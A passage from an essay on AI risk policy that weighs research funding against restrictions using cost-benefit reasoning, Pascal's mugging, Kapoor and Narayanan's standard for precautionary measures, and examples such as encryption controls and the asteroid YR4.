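One year of a slump as deep as that of the early 1930s would lose roughly $15 trillion. A $5 billion research programme that would avert a tenth of that loss is worthwhile if the chance of the slump is more than 1 in 300. Delaying AI's benefits by a year might cost $5 trillion over a decade. Even if the delay averted the entire loss, it would be worthwhile only if the slump were at least 33 per cent likely. Evidence that is much too weak to justify the delay can therefore still justify funding the research.

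This reasoning can go wrong when the imagined loss has no limit. Suppose an unarmed mugger promises to bring you $1 million tomorrow if you give him the $10 in your wallet today. If you think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will keep his word, the offer is worth $100 on average. If you hesitate, he can promise more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested limiting how much any outcome can count or disregarding very small probabilities. He considered existential risk from AI "still science fiction" but wanted more economists to study it.

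Arguments about economic collapse are less open to this abuse than arguments about extinction. The loss may be enormous, but people can estimate it from past depressions, without counting trillions of people who might live in the far future. Price also notes that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is true of the surveys, but an argument that relies on them is subject to all their problems.

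Restrictions take away people's freedom, so a favourable calculation isn't enough to justify them. Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher standard for a measure that acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who have done nothing wrong, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the American government's efforts to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. The government eventually gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. If the government had succeeded, payment systems would now be easier to attack.

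By this standard, requiring large banks to practise operating without their AI systems would need little justification. Requiring tests of powerful models before release would need somewhat more, and banning the publication of models that anyone can download would need a great deal. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for testing agents more carefully, since the harm is no longer only a prediction, but they do not by themselves justify a general ban on AI agents.

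Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether it is really zero but research might settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled out a collision at little cost. A danger that is speculative in this sense is therefore a good candidate for research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support more funding for research on AI's risks, although they want more of it to examine how people actually use and misuse the technology.

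Confident predictions of safety are speculative too. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from subprime mortgages seemed likely to stay contained. He had excellent data and no wish to mislead anyone, but the financial crisis followed. The claim that institutions will adapt to AI is also a forecast about a situation nobody has seen. Parts of it are fairly easy to check, for example by testing whether a hospital can run for a day without its AI system.
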